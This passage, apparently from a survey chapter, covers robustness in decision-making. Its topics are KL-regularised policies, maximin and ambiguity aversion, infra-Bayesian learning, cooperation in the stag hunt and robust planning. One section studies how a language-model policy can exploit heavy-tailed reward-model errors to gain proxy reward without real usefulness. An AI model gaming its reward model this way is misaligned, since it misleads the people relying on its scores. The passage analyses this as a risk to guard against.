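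Even in the KL version, a larger set comes with a lower guarantee. Suppose the true rewards are 0.5 for A and 1.1 for B. Of the three sets in the table, only the one for α = 1 includes them. The policy for α = 1 earns 0.661, above its guarantee, while the policy for α = 5 earns 0.504, far below its own. If the rewards were 1 and 0 after all, the two policies would earn 0.731 and 0.993 respectively. Stronger regularisation protects against larger errors but lowers the agent's earnings when there are none. Eysenbach and Levine similarly warn that a policy robust to everything may have to do nothing.

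### From a set of errors to a penalty

A designer may prefer to start from the errors and derive the penalty, as Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) do in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, the set that Derman and colleagues associate with a KL penalty gives the same worst case but is smaller. It sets a separate floor under each action's reward. In the two-action example both floors are 0.717, so the set excludes B's original reward of 0.

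Derman and colleagues also cover changes in the dynamics by penalising the agent's value estimates as well as its policy. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) develops the same idea. The aim is to get robustness guarantees with less computation than solving the adversary's problem directly.

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) covers any convex regulariser. As Brekelmans and colleagues restate it, the paper's theorem converts the regularised problem into an ordinary one with a modified reward, plus a penalty for the modification. The theorem describes the adversary in terms of state values rather than the agent's policy, and the two descriptions agree when the policy is optimal.

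Eysenbach and Levine prove that for any collection of reward functions, there is a training reward for which the maximum-entropy policy is also the maximin policy. That training reward is the logarithm of the maximin policy, so a designer would already need to know the policy to write the reward down. They also give a practical approximation that searches for a training reward whose covered set includes every reward function in the collection. On bandits with five arms and five candidate reward functions, the resulting policy's worst-case reward came close to the best possible.

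### Changes in the dynamics

A guarantee about rewards does not automatically extend to changes in how the environment responds to actions (its dynamics). Eysenbach and Levine prove a result for dynamics, but it requires positive rewards and a different training objective. The agent must train on the logarithm of the reward, divided by the number of steps, plus a term for how unpredictable the next state is. The designer can ignore this term if the noise is the same everywhere, but otherwise needs a good model of the dynamics to calculate it.

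The theorem also covers an unusual set of dynamics. In Eysenbach and Levine's example with normally distributed noise, the adversary can push the next state to one side only if it also makes the noise more variable. Their measure treats a push that leaves the variance unchanged as infinitely large, so the theorem does not cover even a steady side wind. They acknowledge that maximum-entropy policies may not be robust to the sets of dynamics that control engineers normally use.

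The printed bound is also too high. In a one-step task with two actions that always give a reward of 1 and lead to the same state, it puts the worst-case total of reward and entropy at 2 or more, but the actual total is only 1.69. The proof leaves out a term for the adversary's budget. If the budget is fixed, including this term lowers the bound but does not change which policy maximises it.

Their experiments give more direct support. In one simulation, a robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal. The policy from standard training learned a single route and almost always hit an obstacle that the experimenters added afterwards. The maximum-entropy policy learned many routes and often got past the obstacle. In another task, the arm had to insert a peg into a hole. Both policies coped with small worst-case shifts of the hole, but only the maximum-entropy policy coped with shifts of 1.5 to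 2 cm, and neither coped with larger ones.

Adding noise to a finished policy is not an adequate substitute for maximum-entropy training. In a navigation test, added noise helped the standard policy get around a new obstacle, but only by sending it into hazardous areas. The maximum-entropy policy randomised little near the hazards and more where it was safe. These results suggest that maximum-entropy policies cope with moderate changes that leave some of their learned routes open.

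### Reward errors with heavy tails

Developers of language models often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. They train a reward model on human judgements, then train the language model to score well on it, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. The reward model makes errors, and the limit on costs shows when the penalty can protect against them.

Let e(x) be the amount by which the reward model overrates output x. The same conjugacy argument shows that the policy's average true utility is at least the regularised objective minus

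(1/α) log Σ π₀(x) exp(αe(x)).

If the errors under the original model are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, this correction is α/2, so the guarantee is 1 lower at α = 2. If the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are so common that the sum is infinite for every positive α, no strength of regularisation gives a guarantee.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. It also proves that when the errors are light-tailed, weakening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high utility.

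Suppose, for example, that the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² for any t above 1. A policy can copy the original model 99% of the time and otherwise choose outputs with errors above one million. Its divergence from the original model is at most 0.01 × log(10¹²) = 0.28 nats, yet its average reward rises by more than 10,000. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the outputs are no better than before. With normally distributed errors of variance 1, the same policy would have a divergence of about five billion nats.

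Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. They warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy-tailed distributions are common in real applications.

### References that only imitate a trusted policy

A KL penalty can also fail because of its reference policy. Suppose a trusted person would never take some action. A reference policy that matched this person exactly would give the action zero probability, so the penalty for taking it would be infinite. In practice, the reference policy is usually a model trained to imitate such people. If the model is uncertain and gives the action a probability of one in a thousand, an agent that always takes the action has a KL divergence from the model of only 6.9 nats. At α = 2 the penalty is 3.5 units of reward, which a large enough payoff can outweigh.

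*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes a "pessimistic" imitator, which gives low probabilities to actions it is unsure about. These probabilities may add up to less than one. With enough pessimism, a penalty based on this imitator is at least as strong as one based on the trusted policy itself. The paper summarises the change as going from "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do" to "Don't do anything I might never do".

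The drawback is that every available policy may then be far from the reference. The paper therefore lets the agent decline to act and ask for help, which could require human oversight indefinitely. This trade is sensible when a forbidden action could do serious harm, but would be hard to sustain for a system that has to act thousands of times an hour.

### False observations

An attacker who falsifies an agent's observations can defeat a regularised policy without changing any rewards. Suppose that in one state action A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, while in a similar state the rewards are reversed. With a uniform reference and α = 2, the agent takes the better action 88.1% of the time in both states. If an attacker makes each state look like the other, the agent's average reward falls to 0.119, below the 0.717 guaranteed against reward changes. The KL penalty compares the policy with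 its reference in each state, but does not stop the policy from changing abruptly between similar observations.

Regularisers against such attacks instead compare the policy's behaviour on the true observation with its behaviour on altered ones. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) analyses three of them. SA-Reg penalises the difference directly. Radial trains the agent as if an attacker had made good actions as unlikely as possible and bad ones as likely as possible. WocaR-RL trains the agent to favour actions that still work well under attack.

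For SA-Reg, they correct an earlier bound on how much an attack can reduce the agent's total discounted reward, or *return*. The loss is at most

[2R / (1 − γ)²] × the average difference in behaviour,

where R is the largest possible reward in absolute terms and γ is the discount factor. The difference is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. Their new bounds for Radial and WocaR-RL also contain this difference, which helps explain why adding SA-Reg to either method improves results.

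The constants are very large. At γ = 0.99 the SA-Reg bound is 20,000R times the difference, but no attack can reduce the return by more than 200R. The bound is therefore informative only if the attack changes the action probabilities by less than 0.01 on average. Andam and colleagues also estimate the constants from data and drop some terms during training, so the case for their methods depends mainly on their tests.

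Those tests are extensive. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each method in each of three simulated walking and running tasks. They also introduced methods, with names beginning "RaC", that adjust the weight of the regulariser during training. The table gives each method's return under the most damaging of three types of attack:

| Task | WocaR-RL | WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | Best method tested |
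|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −89 | 4,397 | 4,802 (RaC-SA) |
| Hopper | 596 | 1,151 | 1,487 (RaC-Radial) |
| Walker2d | 185 | 4,444 | 4,644 (RaC-Radial) |

WocaR-RL alone scored 5,666 in HalfCheetah without an attack, so a good normal score is weak evidence of robustness. For each method, Andam and colleagues report the trained agent that did best under attack, so the figures show what careful tuning can achieve rather than what a typical training run would produce. Adjusting the weight did not always help. In Hopper, RaC-SA scored 1,074 under attack, slightly less than the 1,129 of SA-Reg alone.

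A stricter robustness target can lower a policy's score under attack. In HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial scored 4,680 under one type of attack when the training target allowed a loss of 20% of the normal return, but 888 when it allowed 10%.

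## Maximin choice and aversion to unknown probabilities

A KL-regularised policy is kept close to a reference policy, and its guarantee covers a definite set of reward errors. But an agent may also know almost nothing about the probabilities it faces. Maximin handles this by choosing the option with the best worst case. Decision theorists have long disputed whether that is reasonable caution or baseless pessimism, and the dispute matters to any agent that cannot tell whether its environment is friendly or hostile.

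### Wald's rule and Ellsberg's urn

The statistician Abraham Wald made maximin a general principle in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). He treated a decision as a zero-sum game against nature, which chooses the true state of the world s. The agent picks the option x with the highest value of

min U(x, s), taken over all states s that it considers possible.

Statisticians usually count losses instead of payoffs, so they call the same rule *minimax*.

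Wald was advising statisticians, but Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that ordinary people also avoid unknown odds. One of his urns holds 90 balls. Exactly 30 are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each of these bets pays 1 if it wins:

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
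| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No single belief about the urn fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies a belief that black's chance is below 1/3. "Red or yellow" wins whenever the ball is not black, so preferring "black or yellow" implies a belief that black's chance is above 1/3. Risk aversion cannot explain the pattern, because with only two possible payoffs every expected-utility maximiser takes the bet with the higher chance of winning. An agent that compares each bet's lowest possible chance of winning makes both choices, since that chance is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, and 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

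### From preferences to a set of priors

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) showed which preferences lead to this behaviour. In their *maxmin expected utility*, an agent has a set K of probability distributions over states, called priors, and values an option f at

min Σ p(s) u(f(s)), taken over all priors p in K.

Their options, which they call acts, assign to each state a lottery with known odds. This lets the agent mix two acts by tossing a coin between them. Several of their axioms are standard: the agent can rank all acts consistently, the ranking has no sudden jumps, and an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. Two axioms distinguish the theory:

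- *Certainty independence*: if the agent prefers f to g, it still does after mixing both, in the same proportion, with an act that is the same in every state.
- *Uncertainty aversion*: if f and g are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

Ordinary expected utility requires independence for mixtures with every act, and this stronger axiom leaves only one prior. It rules out a pessimist's preferences over bets on Ellsberg's urn. The pessimist values a bet on black and a bet on yellow at 0 each, but it places a higher value on tossing a fair coin to choose between them, because it then has a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

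Certainty independence and uncertainty aversion, together with the standard axioms, make the agent's valuation coherent in the sense defined earlier for risk measures. The agent's value is therefore again the lowest average over a fixed set of distributions.

The set K describes the agent's choices and need not match its evidence. Someone who knows only that the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3 may choose as if the range were 0.2 to 0.5. K therefore reflects both what the agent knows and how cautious it is.

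An agent can have a set of priors without being pessimistic. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) cites a result by Giron and Rios, who allow an agent to leave some pairs of options unranked. Their axioms lead to a convex set of priors, just as Leonard Savage's axioms for complete rankings lead to a single prior. The agent is pessimistic when it has to rank all the options and uses the worst prior to do so.

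### One choice under several rules

Suppose a known urn holds 10 balls, 4 of them red, and an unknown urn holds 10 balls, either 2 or 9 of them red. The agent picks an urn, draws a ball, and wins 1 if it is red. Let v(m) be the chance of winning with the unknown urn if its composition is m, so v(m) is either 0.2 or 0.9. The chance of winning with the known urn is 0.4.

Wald's rule values the unknown urn at 0.2 and picks the known one. Maxmin expected utility does the same if K contains every probability distribution over the two compositions. If the agent knows that the unknown urn has at least a 30% chance of containing 9 red balls, its value under the worst prior is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and the agent picks it.

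Leonid Hurwicz proposed a weighted average of the best and worst cases, with a weight h that measures optimism:

h × max v(m) + (1 − h) × min v(m).

The unknown urn wins if h is above 2/7.

*Variational preferences*, which Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini introduced in 2006, weaken certainty independence so that the agent's caution may depend on the size of the stakes. They replace the fixed set with a charge c(p) for each prior:

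min [Σ p(m) v(m) + c(p)], taken over all priors p.

Maxmin expected utility is the case in which the charge is zero inside K and infinite outside it. *Multiplier preferences* use the KL penalty described earlier as the charge. Tomasz Strzalecki showed in 2011 that multiplier preferences follow from the variational axioms if the agent's ranking of two acts also ignores all states in which the acts agree.

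The multiplier rule produces an aversion to unknown odds only if the imaginary adversary can change the odds of the compositions but not the draw of the ball. If it could change the draw, it would threaten both urns alike, so the agent would rank them by their average chance of winning. With even odds on the two compositions, the agent would then always pick the unknown urn.

The *smooth* model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) uses a prior q over the compositions and a function φ that curves downwards, so that low chances of winning count for more:

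φ⁻¹[Σ q(m) φ(v(m))].

With φ(v) = −exp(−|β|v) this equals the multiplier rule, but other functions are possible.

For rules that need a prior, the next table treats the two compositions as equally likely. The variational row uses the penalty k(2p − 1)², where p is the adjusted probability of the composition with 2 red balls.

| Rule | Milder setting | Value | Stronger setting | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
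| Hurwicz | h = 0.5 | 0.550 | h = 0.2 | 0.340 |
| Variational, quadratic charge | k = 0.25 | 0.428 | k = 0.2 | 0.397 |
| Multiplier | β = −2 | 0.436 | β = −5 | 0.333 |
| Smooth | φ(v) = log v | 0.424 | φ(v) = −1/v | 0.327 |

Every rule in the table picks the unknown urn at its milder parameter setting and the known urn at its stronger one, so the choice of parameter matters more here than the choice of formula.

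Savage's *minimax regret* compares each option with the best one for the same composition, and minimises the largest shortfall:

max over m of [best payoff under m − payoff of x under m].

The largest regret is 0.2 for the unknown urn and 0.5 for the known urn, so this rule picks the unknown urn without any prior or parameter. The rule's weakness is that options the agent rejects can affect its choice. If the agent may also bet on black from the unknown urn, which wins with a chance of 0.8 or 0.1, the largest regret rises to 0.6 for red, stays at 0.5 for the known urn and is 0.8 for black. The agent now switches from red to the known urn, even though it would not bet on black.

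The extra bet also changes the maximin choice from the known urn to the unknown one if the agent may randomise. Tossing a coin to choose between red and black guarantees a 0.5 chance of winning, which is higher than the known urn's.

### Does ignorance justify pessimism?

An agent that knows nothing about an urn's composition has no more reason to expect the worst composition than the best. Hurwicz's rule with h = 1, which ranks options only by their best case, is therefore as consistent with the agent's knowledge as maximin. Wald's game gives a reason for pessimism when nature is an opponent, but an urn is not an opponent.

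Bayesians also object that an unknown attitude is like any other unknown, so the agent can assign probabilities to it and average. In the two-box game, suppose the agent thinks the other party is a friend with probability 0.3, a foe with probability 0.1 and random otherwise. Always opening the same box then wins 60% of the time, while a maximin agent tosses a coin and wins only 50%. The maximin agent also seems to hold contradictory beliefs, because in the urn example it refuses to bet on red as if it were sure there were 2 red balls, and refuses to bet on black as if it were sure there were 9 red balls.

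One reply is that the agent may have no basis for figures such as 0.3 and 0.1. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this position with a question from Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler: are Cydophines also Abordites? Someone who has never heard either word gains nothing by answering "50%" instead of "I don't know". The paper traces the opposing view, that refusing to form a prior is irrational, to Al-Najjar and Weinstein. The example shows that some priors are made up, but not that assuming the worst case is better. An agent that recognises its ignorance could instead stop or follow a default policy.

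A stronger reply is that maximin gives a guarantee. Flipping a coin wins half the time against friend, foe or chance. The Bayesian's 60% win rate depends on its prior, and falls to 40% if the true probabilities of friend and foe are reversed.

Aryal and colleagues measured both sides of this trade in a second experiment with slot machines. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The pessimistic agent assigns no probability to being in a risky world and plans for the worse of the two possibilities. The Bayesian agents start from a prior probability. The table gives the rate of catastrophe and the median regret, measured against the best policy for someone who knows the true world:

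| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Pessimistic | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Pessimistic | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The regret figures imply 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. In the mostly safe setting, where the danger was almost never present, the pessimistic agent therefore typically chose the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds.

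The comparison also favours pessimism because it gives the Bayesian an extreme prior. By calculation, a Bayesian that knows which arm gives the higher reward will avoid that arm once the probability of a risky world exceeds 4%. A Bayesian with an even prior over the worlds would therefore have been as careful as the pessimist. Averaging fails here only when the agent is confident that it does not face a large loss and is wrong.

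### When every model leaves out the truth

Another argument for sets is that an agent may be unable to represent its environment exactly. Bayesian learning has its strongest guarantees when one of the agent's models is exactly right, which is hard to achieve when the environment contains other agents. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against the whole class may lie outside it. If both players use such a strategy, each faces an opponent that its own models exclude.

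*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed from 2020, allows models to be incomplete. Each model gives a set of possible outcome distributions for every action, without specifying which one applies. A robot might have precise probabilities for how objects move but only a range for how people behave. The agent is pessimistic within a model and learns from experience which models hold.

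Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, turned this into a learning problem with a measurable goal. An adversary may choose any distribution that the true model allows, and may change its choice every round. Let V* be the best average reward that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true model. After T rounds,

regret = T × V* − the learner's expected total reward.

The learner therefore competes with a cautious agent that knows the right model, not one that can foresee the adversary's choices. Appel and Kosoy (2025) explain in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that this difference matters because, in some sequential problems, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length, and the maximin standard avoids this growth.

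This kind of learner can also benefit from an environment that is more favourable than it had to be. Several models may be true at once, and a learner with low regret for all of them gets about as much reward as the most favourable true model guarantees. In the two-armed example from the start, Aryal and colleagues' agent never switched to an arm that kept giving a reward of 0.7, because its only model allowed that arm to drop to 0.3 at any time. A low-regret learner that also considered a model in which the arm always gives at least 0.7 would have switched if that model was true.

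Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of order H√(S³AT) for T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, ignoring logarithmic factors. The earlier bound was of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3). The new bound grows more slowly with T, but it can take many episodes to become the smaller of the two. Ignoring constants, this takes 40 episodes with 4 actions, 10 steps and 10 states, and 400 million with 100 states. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

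Kosoy and Pathak address the computing problem for a narrow class of cases in which actions and outcomes are points in two balls, rewards are linear, and each model limits the average outcome by linear equations. Their learner keeps an ellipsoid of action-outcome pairs that the data support. It picks the action with the best worst-case score, plays it repeatedly, and enlarges the ellipsoid as soon as the average outcome strays too far. Regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The running time is polynomial.

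Small changes make the problem *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems with no known fast method. One such change is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list. Finding the best action is then hard even when the model is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where finding the best action is easy but learning is still hard. Their paper appeared in October 2026. They credit OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra with improving the bound from T^(2/3) to √T, and AI models drafted the appendix proofs from the authors' notes, so independent checking would be valuable.

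### The choice of set

A guarantee over a set of models holds only for the models in that set, but a large set can make every risky option look worthless. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) argues that the set should strictly reflect the evidence in the training data. It builds the set using *relative likelihood*, keeping every model whose likelihood on the data is at least a given fraction of the best model's.

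The cut-off fraction still has to be chosen, and the choice can change the agent's decision. Suppose an agent has drawn 10 balls from an urn of unknown composition, replacing each one, and 6 were red. With a cut-off of 15%, the set contains every proportion of red from 0.30 to 0.85, and a maximin agent prefers an urn known to contain 40% red balls. With a cut-off of 50%, the lower end rises to 0.41, and the agent prefers the urn it has sampled. More data reduce the problem. After 60 reds in 100 draws, the lower end is 0.50 even with the 15% cut-off, so the agent prefers the sampled urn under either cut-off.

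More data may not help against an opponent that can change its behaviour, so the designer has to judge what the opponent might do next.

### New information and old plans

Maximin agents can make a plan and then abandon it when they learn something they had fully anticipated. In Ellsberg's urn, the agent prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Suppose that someone will draw a ball, tell the agent whether it is yellow, and let it change its bet. The agent plans to keep "black or yellow" whatever it hears. If the ball is yellow, both bets win, so it has no reason to switch. If the ball is not yellow, the agent updates each prior by Bayes' rule, which puts the chance of black between 0 and 2/3 and the chance of red between 1/3 and 1. Red now has the higher minimum, so the agent switches to "red or yellow".

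The infra-Bayesian update avoids this reversal by keeping a record of the outcomes that the news ruled out. Each model carries an offset, and the update adds to it the payoff that the agent would have expected from those outcomes. Let b be the proportion of black balls, so that yellow has the proportion 2/3 − b. After the news, the two bets are worth:

- black: b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3 for every composition
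- red: 1/3 + (2/3 − b) = 1 − b, which is 1/3 at worst.

The agent stays with black, as planned. For a Bayesian with a single prior, the offset would add the same number to both bets, so it could not affect the choice.

The consistent agent's decision depends on the prize for a yellow ball, even though the agent knows that no yellow ball was drawn. If a yellow ball would have paid nothing, the offsets would be zero and the agent would choose red after the same news. Many decision theorists find this dependence as odd as changing the plan, but an agent that reacts to unknown odds as in Ellsberg's example has to accept one or the other.

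### Cooperation that pessimism gives up

In the *stag hunt*, two players each choose to hunt either a stag, which they can catch only together, or a hare, which either can catch alone. *Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* (Liu and Fang, 2023) uses payoffs of 2 each for hunting the stag together, −10 for hunting it alone and 1 for the hare. A maximin player always chooses the hare, so two maximin players earn 1 each when both could have had 2, and neither finds out whether the other would have cooperated.

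An agent that maximises its average payoff hunts the stag only if it is at least 92% sure that its partner will too. A risk-sensitive agent that applies the certainty equivalent to its belief must be 95.5% sure at β = −0.1 and about 99.999% sure at β = −1, but only 37% sure at β = 1. With a possible loss this large, mild pessimism hardly changes the required trust, but moderate pessimism makes cooperation practically impossible.

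Learning from rewards doesn't solve the problem. Liu and Fang prove that if both players start with random strategies and improve them by following the gradient of their average payoff, their chance of ending up hunting the stag depends on the size of the loss. For these payoffs, their formula gives 1/144, or about 0.7%.

Their method, ARSP, makes the agents temporarily optimistic. Each agent estimates the whole distribution of its future returns and adds a bonus to actions whose best possible returns are very high. The bonus fades during training, so the final policy chooses actions by their average return. Each agent also learns to predict its partner's actions. After training, it no longer receives rewards, but it keeps adjusting to what it sees the partner do.

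Liu and Fang tested ARSP with five random seeds on the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, each repeated for ten rounds, and on two grid games. Pairs of ARSP agents learned to cooperate reliably in both repeated games, while the other methods did not. They then paired trained agents with partners that defect:

| Game | Cooperative partner | Defecting partner, no prediction of partner | Defecting partner, with prediction |
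|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 20 | −100 | 0.65 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 20 | −5 | −1.08 |

Without the prediction task, the optimistic agent hunted the stag alone in all ten rounds. With it, the agent started by cooperating and then protected itself. A single attempt to cooperate with a partner that never cooperates would leave a total of −1 in the stag hunt, so the reported 0.65 suggests that the "defecting" partner sometimes cooperated. The results support combining optimism with a way to detect betrayal, and they show how much an optimistic agent can lose without one. Both agents in training were equally optimistic, which made cooperation easier to find than it would be with a stranger.

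People also seem to adjust to the other player. In *The effect of model uncertainty on cooperation in sensorimotor interactions* (Grau-Moya, Hez and colleagues, 2013), participants played a stag-hunt-like game against a virtual player in virtual reality. Payoffs were forces that opposed the participants' movements, so a bad result meant harder work. The experiment varied the virtual player's sensitivity to risk, and participants changed how much they cooperated in response. Their first moves, before they had learned much about the other player, already showed risk-sensitive biases. This fits a player who starts with a general attitude to unknown partners and revises it, which a fixed maximin rule does not allow.

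### Attitudes learned in training

In 2022, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues studied whether an artificial agent could acquire such attitudes from experience. They started from *meta-learning*, in which an agent with a memory trains on many tasks and learns to adapt to a new one. Earlier work had shown that this normally produces an agent that behaves like a Bayesian and chooses according to average payoffs.

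The training environment reacted to the agent's own value estimates so that the agent would become sensitive to risk. After each action, the simulator drew several possible next states and chose among them with weights exp(βV), where V was the agent's current estimate of a state's value. A negative β made disappointing results more common, and a positive β made them rarer. The agent's estimates reflect these altered probabilities but omit the penalty on the adversary for altering them, which the certainty equivalent includes. The calculated value of the fair coin at β = −2 is therefore 0.119, whereas its certainty equivalent is 0.283.

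The main tests used urns of ten marbles worth −1, 0 or 1. The agent chose between a safe urn containing only zeros and a mixed urn, and the tests covered all 66 possible mixtures. Agents trained with β = −1 mostly took the safe urn, and those trained with higher β took the mixed urn more often. When agents had to discover the contents over 20 draws, those with β at or below zero tried the safe urn first. This was sensible because its marbles were all the same, so one draw revealed its contents.

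To make an agent that could detect and respond to unknown odds, the researchers trained 20 agents separately on the familiar colours, then trained a further agent that saw only those agents' value estimates. The 20 agents agreed on familiar urns but disagreed on urns with a new colour, and the disagreement grew with the number of new marbles. The further agent's training included blue marbles, which the 20 had never seen, and it learned whether disagreement tended to precede gains or losses.

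The test used yellow marbles, which no agent had seen before. Agents that had received a reward of −1 for blue marbles avoided urns with yellow marbles, while those that had received a high reward for blue preferred them. The same happened in a grid world with 20 scattered marbles, where the cautious agents picked up fewer marbles of an unfamiliar colour. They also collected slightly fewer good marbles, because avoiding more squares made these harder to reach.

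These agents generalized from blue marbles to yellow ones rather than reasoning about what they did not know, which works only to the extent that the two are alike. An agent that has learned in training that surprises are harmless will approach a hostile one just as confidently. Four years later, Aryal and colleagues instead built the worst-case rule into the agent. Its caution therefore doesn't depend on what it happened to encounter in the past, but it also can't fade when the environment turns out to be friendly.

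## Decisions over many steps

An agent that opens a box collects its payoff and the problem ends, but more often one choice determines which choices come next, and the environment may act in between. The standard method is to work backwards from the last decision, counting the value of each decision as part of the payoff of the one before it. This gives the best plan for an agent that maximises its average payoff, but it may not for a risk-sensitive or robust agent, depending on how the agent values risk and what the adversary can change between steps.

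### One formula for every node

In the decision trees of Ortega and Braun, each node stands for everything that has happened so far, and each has its own inverse temperature. Let h be the history, x the next move, Q(x|h) its prior probability and R(x|h) its immediate reward. The value of the node is

V(h) = (1/β_h) log Σ Q(x|h) exp(β_h [R(x|h) + V(h, x)]), summed over all moves x.

At the agent's own nodes, β_h is the agent's α. The formula is the certainty equivalent with the value of what comes next added to each payoff. Its limits are again the maximum, the average and the minimum, depending on β_h. A tree of maxima and averages gives *expectimax*, the rule for planning against chance. A tree of maxima and minima gives *minimax*, the rule for opponents who take turns. A tree with all three gives *expectiminimax*, the rule for games such as backgammon that also involve dice.

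Suppose an agent can take a sure 0.4 or play a game. If it plays, someone tosses a fair coin. Heads pays 1 and ends the game. After tails, the agent chooses between a sure 0.2 and a second fair coin that pays 1 or nothing. With a fully rational agent, the values are:

| First toss | Second toss | Value after tails | Value of playing | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Chance | 0.5 | 0.75 | Play |
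| Unlimited foe | Unlimited foe | 0.2 | 0.2 | Sure 0.4 |
| Chance | Unlimited foe | 0.2 | 0.6 | Play |
| β = −2 | β = −2 | 0.283 | 0.523 | Play |

The first three rows are expectimax, minimax and expectiminimax. In the last row, the second coin is worth 0.283, so the agent prefers it to the sure 0.2. The first toss then leads to 1 or 0.283, and applying the formula again gives 0.523 as the value of playing. An agent with α = 5 and even priors plays only 61% of the time. It allows for its own limited thinking after tails, which lowers the value there to 0.246 and the value of playing to 0.492.

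Treating the two gambles as one gives the same answer for the last row. An agent that gambles both times has a 75% chance of ending with 1, and the certainty equivalent of a single gamble with those odds at β = −2 is also 0.523. The two methods agree because KL penalties add up over steps. Whether an adversary alters one toss at a time or the whole sequence at once, it raises the chance of ending with nothing from 25% to 71%.

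The shortcut requires the same inverse temperature at every node. That would rule out a rational agent facing a foe, since the agent needs a positive value and the foe a negative one. Ortega and Braun therefore adjust the rewards so that each node can have its own inverse temperature without changing its choice probabilities, which leads to the recursion above.

Randomising gives no protection in these trees because the environment responds to the agent's actual moves, whereas Ortega and Legg's foe knows only the agent's policy.

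### Planning with doubts about the model

A tree has a separate node for every history, so it soon becomes too large to compute. An MDP needs only one value for each state, because the future depends on the past only through the current state. Its *Bellman equation* considers each available action's average immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state, and sets the current state's value to the highest of these totals. The discount factor γ is below 1, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. *Value iteration* repeatedly updates every state's value with this equation until the values converge.

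Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, add two KL charges to this equation. One limits how far the agent's policy can move from a prior policy ρ. The other limits how far an imaginary friend or foe can move the agent's beliefs μ about which model θ of the environment is right. The update is

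F(s) = (1/α) log Σ ρ(a|s) exp(αG(s, a)), summed over actions a, where

G(s, a) = (1/β) log Σ μ(θ|s, a) exp(β E_θ[R + γF(s′)]), summed over models θ.

For each model, the planner first averages the reward and the discounted value of the next state s′. It then combines the models with the β formula, and finally the actions with the α formula. Several familiar planners are limits of this one:

| α | β | Result |
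|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Any, if the agent is sure of one model | Ordinary value iteration |
| Infinite | 0 | Bayesian planning, which averages over models |
| Infinite | Minus infinity | Robust planning for the worst model |
| 0 | Any | The prior policy |

The planner averages over outcomes with known probabilities before it applies the exponential, so β affects only how it treats unknown probabilities, as in the multiplier rule for urns.

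Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that repeating the update converges to a single solution. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the error is at most 0.01 after 66 rounds.

They tested the planner in a grid where reaching the goal pays 1, falling into a hole costs 1 and an ordinary step costs 0.01. Some squares, the "chance tiles", push the agent to a neighbouring square with probabilities it does not know. The agent can choose between wide and narrow corridors, with or without chance tiles:

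| | β = −400 (pessimistic) | β = 400 (optimistic) |
|---|---|---|
| α = 3 (imprecise) | Wide upper corridor | Wide lower corridor, across chance tiles |
| α = 11 (precise) | Narrow upper corridor, without chance tiles | Narrow lower corridor, across two chance tiles |

The imprecise agent needs a wide corridor because its own random moves could take it into a hole. The pessimist avoids the chance tiles, while the optimist counts on them to push it the right way. Caution makes the route longer for both the imprecise agent and the pessimist. More thinking would let the imprecise agent use a narrow corridor, and more data would let the pessimist cross the chance tiles.

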